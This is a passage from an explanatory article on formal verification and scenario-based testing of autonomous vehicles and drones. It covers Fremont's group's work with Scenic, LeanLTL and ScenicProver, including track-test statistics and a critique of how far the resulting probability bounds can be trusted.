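In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops for a moment and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the center of the car came within 2.5 meters of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers picked seven cases for the track, where a motorized platform pulled a dummy across the road:

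| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). If the simulation had no predictive value, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats all 23 runs as independent, even though the 8 runs in the unsafe group covered only two distinct cases.

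Replaying the car's logs suggested why it had failed. Before the collision, the software had stopped detecting the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first.

The simulated and real runs matched less well in their details than in their outcomes. The one unsafe run among the supposedly safe cases came within 1.94 meters of the dummy, compared with 5.85 meters in simulation. In another case, the closest approach ranged from about 3 to 14 meters over five runs. The equipment caused some of this, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

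To separate such errors from those of the simulator, the researchers took four track runs, measured what the dummy had done and simulated each run again five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch in position or time. A path that is 1 meter off at one point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1. The distances between the real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11. The repeated simulations also differed from each other, by about 1 to 4 on average, because of the driving software or its connection to the simulator. If the distance were small enough, a guarantee proved in simulation could carry over to the real car, but Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough.

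### Can tools offer guarantees?

Even with a perfect simulator, a success rate would depend on the scenes the engineer chooses. TaxiNet did worse when it started far from the centerline, so the same network would have scored better on a program with fewer such starts. A search that finds no failures also wouldn't prove that there are none. If 4,000 random runs had all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, at the usual 95% confidence level.

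In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) wrote that tools should be able to offer safety guarantees, but can't yet do so for a whole vehicle. They thought designers should guarantee safety "against reasonably complete scenarios", and that formal methods will be essential for this. But they wrote that existing verification methods do not scale to systems with complex machine-learned perception.

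They mainly proposed dividing the problem using assume-guarantee contracts. For example, a contract might state that the perception system will detect every pedestrian within 30 meters, as long as it is daylight. Engineers could then prove that the planner is safe whenever the contract holds, without also analyzing the neural network. Someone would still have to show that the network fulfills the contract, and the three authors called for better theory and tools for this.

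They also wrote that retraining a component on its failures gives "stronger guarantees of safety", and described TaxiNet as an example. However, the TaxiNet study measured a higher success rate in simulation, which is weaker than a proven guarantee.

Any proof would also cover only the conditions the vehicle was designed for, such as certain roads and weather. Fremont and colleagues therefore wanted each vehicle to carry a monitor that detects when the vehicle is about to leave those conditions. The monitor would have to work from imperfect sensors without raising too many false alarms. After a warning, the vehicle could hand over to a human or switch to a simpler controller that brings it to a safe stop, even in a no-parking zone.

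## What has his group at UC Santa Cruz worked on?

After his 2019 thesis, Fremont moved to UC Santa Cruz. He was an assistant professor there by February 2021, when he gave a talk on Scenic and VerifAI titled *Design and Analysis of AI-Based Cyber-Physical Systems using Formal Scenarios* (2021). By then his thesis work had won the Paul Caspi Memorial Dissertation Award from ACM SIGBED, a professional group for embedded systems research. He is now listed as an associate professor on his UC Santa Cruz home page, but still as an assistant professor on some of the university's other pages.

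Fremont's group at UC Santa Cruz includes the doctoral students Andreas Gittis, Kay Vargas and Eric Vin and the master's students Maciej Buszko, Ethan Makishima and Lucas Radovan, according to an undated member list whose latest graduates finished in 2024. Gittis and Vin wrote the 2022 improvisation paper with Fremont. Former master's students connected Scenic to the simulator AirSim and used it to train a robot arm. Others in the group have studied strategies for the card game Hanabi and ways to optimize quantum circuits.

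Fremont also mentors contributors to his open-source tools. In 2025, he and colleagues offered a project to improve VerifAI's infrastructure and documentation, which they called "relatively poor" compared with Scenic's. For 2026, he and colleagues proposed a tool that displays the distribution a Scenic program defines, which can be hard to see from the code. Fremont and Vin are the mentors.

Fremont writes on his UC Santa Cruz research page that various projects aim at "moving from testing towards full verification" of autonomous systems. Vin is the first author of the main papers in this direction.

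### Scenic in three dimensions

Early versions of Scenic described an essentially flat world and treated every object as a box. This worked for most traffic scenes, but Scenic couldn't place a robot vacuum under a table because it treated their overlapping boxes as a collision. It also ignored obstacles that block the view, so a car behind a building could count as visible. In *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) added three-dimensional geometry, precise shapes and a visibility check that traces rays from the viewer to the object.

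The third dimension made some commands ambiguous. A plane "facing toward" a runway could be level, or its nose could point down at the runway. In Scenic 3.0, `facing toward` only turns the plane, while `facing directly toward` also tilts it.

The new version also accepts any requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, an engineer can require that cars A and B stay out of an intersection until car C is in it. The same requirement took eight lines of code in Scenic 2.

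To test the new features, the researchers simulated a robot vacuum, the iRobot Create, in rooms with furniture and scattered toys. The robot had to clean at least a third of the room within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations at each of six toy counts, from 0 to 16. With 16 toys, the robot failed 44% of the time.

### Proofs about behavior over time

The group proves properties of systems in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *LeanLTL* (Vin, Miller and Fremont, 2025) presents a library for stating and proving LTL properties in Lean. Kyle Miller was also at UC Santa Cruz.

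In ordinary LTL, the basic statements are true or false at each step. "The distance to the next car is below 100" becomes a single letter, p, and the number disappears. Suppose the distance falls by at least 1 at every step unless it is already 0. It must eventually drop below 100, but this doesn't follow from anything LTL can state about p. Other researchers have added arithmetic to LTL, but mostly kept to mathematics that automatic tools can handle. This excludes, for example, trigonometric functions, which models of physical systems often need. LeanLTL allows any mathematics that Lean can express, and the user supplies a proof where the automatic tools fail.

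In one example, a number starts at 5 and each step squares it. To prove that it is always at least 5, it is enough to show that the starting value is at least 5 and that squaring any number that is at least 5 gives a result that is also at least 5. LeanLTL translates the statement about time into these two ordinary facts, which Lean's tools can prove.

LTL normally describes endless runs, but simulations end, and at the last step it is unclear what "next" should mean. LeanLTL therefore has a strong "next", which is false at the last step, and a weak "next", which is true there.

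The paper's longest example is an intersection with two traffic lights. A light stays green as long as cars are waiting at it, and then the other light turns green. Vin and his co-authors proved that exactly one light is green at any time and that each turns green again and again. A light whose queue never emptied would stay green forever, so the proof of the second property needs arithmetic on how many cars arrive and leave at each step.

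### Dividing a braking system into contracts

In 2021, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia proposed assume-guarantee contracts for systems with neural networks. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for such contracts, built on top of Scenic. Its co-authors include Fremont, Seshia and Inigo Incer of the University of Michigan. The first version appeared in November 2025, and a later revision added a second case study.

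Their main example is an automatic emergency braking system, which must keep a car more than 5 meters behind the car in front. It has three components:

- **Perception** estimates the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera, and outputs the median of the three readings. Its contract says that the estimate is always within 0.1 meters of the true distance.
- **Control** sets the throttle and brakes. Its contract says that it brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is below a danger threshold.
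- **The actuator** carries out the commands. Its contract says that full braking reduces the speed by 0.9 meters per second at each time step, or to zero.

The researchers proved in Lean that the car keeps its distance if all three contracts hold, given an accurate speedometer and some simple assumptions about how the cars move. They wrote this proof by hand because it involves multiplication and rounding, and no algorithm can settle every problem of that kind.

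ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a component fulfills its contract. The first is testing in simulated Scenic scenes. A standard statistical formula turns the number of successes into a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. Each bound has a confidence level; 99.9% confidence means that if engineers repeated the whole test many times, at least 99.9% of the bounds would be correct.

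The second kind is a proof in Lean, which raises the bound to 100%. So far, this works directly only for components written in a small subset of Scenic, mainly arithmetic without loops. The third kind is an assumption, for which the engineer enters a probability and confidence level based on, for example, a manufacturer's specifications.

The braking example uses all three. The control system includes a short filter that overrides the normal throttle command when the car is too close, and the researchers proved that this filter always brakes fully when it should. For the actuator, they assumed that the contract holds with at least 99% probability, at 99.9% confidence, because engineers could establish this in separate tests. For perception, they combined proof, assumptions and testing.

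### Adding up the evidence

If one contract holds with probability at least 0.99 and another with probability at least 0.95, both hold with probability at least 0.94, whether or not their failures tend to happen together. The first fails at most 1% of the time and the second at most 5%, so one or both fail at most 6% of the time.

The confidence levels multiply, so two bounds at 99.9% give a combined bound at about 99.8%. Multiplying them is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, which Vin and colleagues state as an assumption. The assumption makes little difference here, because even without it, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 0.1% + 0.1%, so the combined confidence is still at least 99.8%.

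ScenicProver prints the result as an assurance case, a structured argument that shows which tests, proofs and assumptions the overall bound depends on. If engineers retrain the camera's neural network, they need to renew only the evidence that depends on it, whereas if they had tested the car as a whole, they would have to repeat all the tests.

### Skipping tests where a proof applies

In the example, the radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 meters if the car in front is at least 1.8 meters wide. The laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

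When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, and the median can't lie outside their range. If the true distance is 20 meters, the radar might give 19.95, the laser 20.05 and the camera 30. The median is 20.05, which is accurate despite the camera's error. The researchers proved in Lean that the perception system is always accurate in these conditions, as long as the manufacturers' guarantees are true, so they only had to test the other conditions.

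To combine the two results, they introduced a rule called the weak merge, under which the proven contract has to hold only in good conditions and the tested one only in the rest. The overall probability of success is therefore a weighted average. If good conditions make up 35% of cases and the system succeeds in 90% of the others, it succeeds in 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 93.5% of all cases.

In practice, ScenicProver doesn't require these shares as input. It generates a random situation and checks the weather and the width of the car in front to see whether the proof applies. If it does, ScenicProver immediately counts a success. Otherwise, it runs the simulation. This saves time only if the starting scene already shows whether the proof applies.

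### A car and a drone

In the braking study, about 35% of cases needed no simulation. After 8 hours of testing, the bound for the perception system was 95.59%. Combined with an assumed 99% for the actuator, this gave an overall bound of 94.59%. Without the sensor guarantees, 8 hours of testing gave 91.55%. The weak merge exceeded that figure within 15 minutes.

The second study was about an inspection drone that must stay more than 1 meter from a wall and the floor. The drone estimates its position in two ways, by satellite navigation and by combining camera images with motion sensors. The researchers assumed that satellite navigation is accurate to 0.3 meters when reception is good, and that the other method is equally accurate when the horizontal wind is at most 6 meters per second. The controller uses the more cautious of the two estimates and slows the drone as it approaches. For example,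 at an estimated 4.2 meters from the wall, the controller allows an approach speed of at most 1 meter per second, and at 3.2 meters it allows no further approach.

For the drone, 53% of cases needed no simulation. The table below gives the results of both studies, with 8 hours of testing per row. Failures in the braking study are violations of the perception contract, not necessarily cases where the car came too close.

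| Study and method | Valid simulations | Failures | Cases settled by proof | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, without sensor guarantees | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 91.55% |
| Braking, with weak merge | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 94.59% |
| Drone, tested as a whole | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with weak merge | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

For the drone, neither method found a failure. But with the weak merge, the proof more than doubled the number of cases that counted, which lowered the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence from 0.39% to 0.19%.

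The researchers wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which took only a few minutes, although they considered the two studies similarly complex. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the AI can't lead to a false proof being accepted. But Lean doesn't check whether the contracts specify the right properties or whether the assumptions are true.

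### How far the bounds can be trusted

If the sensor guarantees hold in the simulator, both methods in the braking tests estimate the same probability, so their failure rates should be about equal. But the perception system failed in 6.1% of cases without the weak merge (220 of 3,594) and in 3.6% with it (197 of 5,519, including the cases settled by proof). This difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke its guarantee, in which case the weak merge counted some failures as successes. The two sets of tests may also have differed in some other way. At the higher failure rate, the extra cases would have raised the bound by about 0.3 percentage points instead of 3.

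The baseline in the braking study tested only the perception contract and kept the proof for the controller and the assumed 99% for the actuator, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system "as a monolith". A more direct test would count how often the car comes within 5 meters of the car in front. That could give a higher bound than either method, because a distance estimate that is briefly off by 0.2 meters violates the perception contract even if the car never gets too close.

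In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) noted a related weakness of contract-based approaches, which "cannot quantify system safety if the contracts are not met". They proposed their own probabilistic method a few months before ScenicProver appeared. ScenicProver partly avoids this problem because it can work with a contract that holds only 95% of the time. But it doesn't count any of the other 5% of cases as safe, even if the system usually stays safe in them.

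The braking system is also much simpler than a real one. Each of its three sensors takes the true distance and adds an error. None of them processes real or simulated images, and the "camera" adds random noise instead of running a neural network. The car starts from rest, neither car goes faster than 5.4 meters per second (about 19 km/h), and the car in front never brakes harder than the car behind it can. Vin and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified both studies to illustrate the method, and leave a larger industrial case study for future work.

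Finally, the test results apply only to the simulated system, as Vin and colleagues note in a footnote. They leave to future work the gap between simulation and reality, which the 2020 track tests had already exposed. The ScenicProver team also plans to add methods for analyzing neural networks directly and to derive component contracts automatically from the requirements for the whole system. Engineers currently have to write those contracts themselves.
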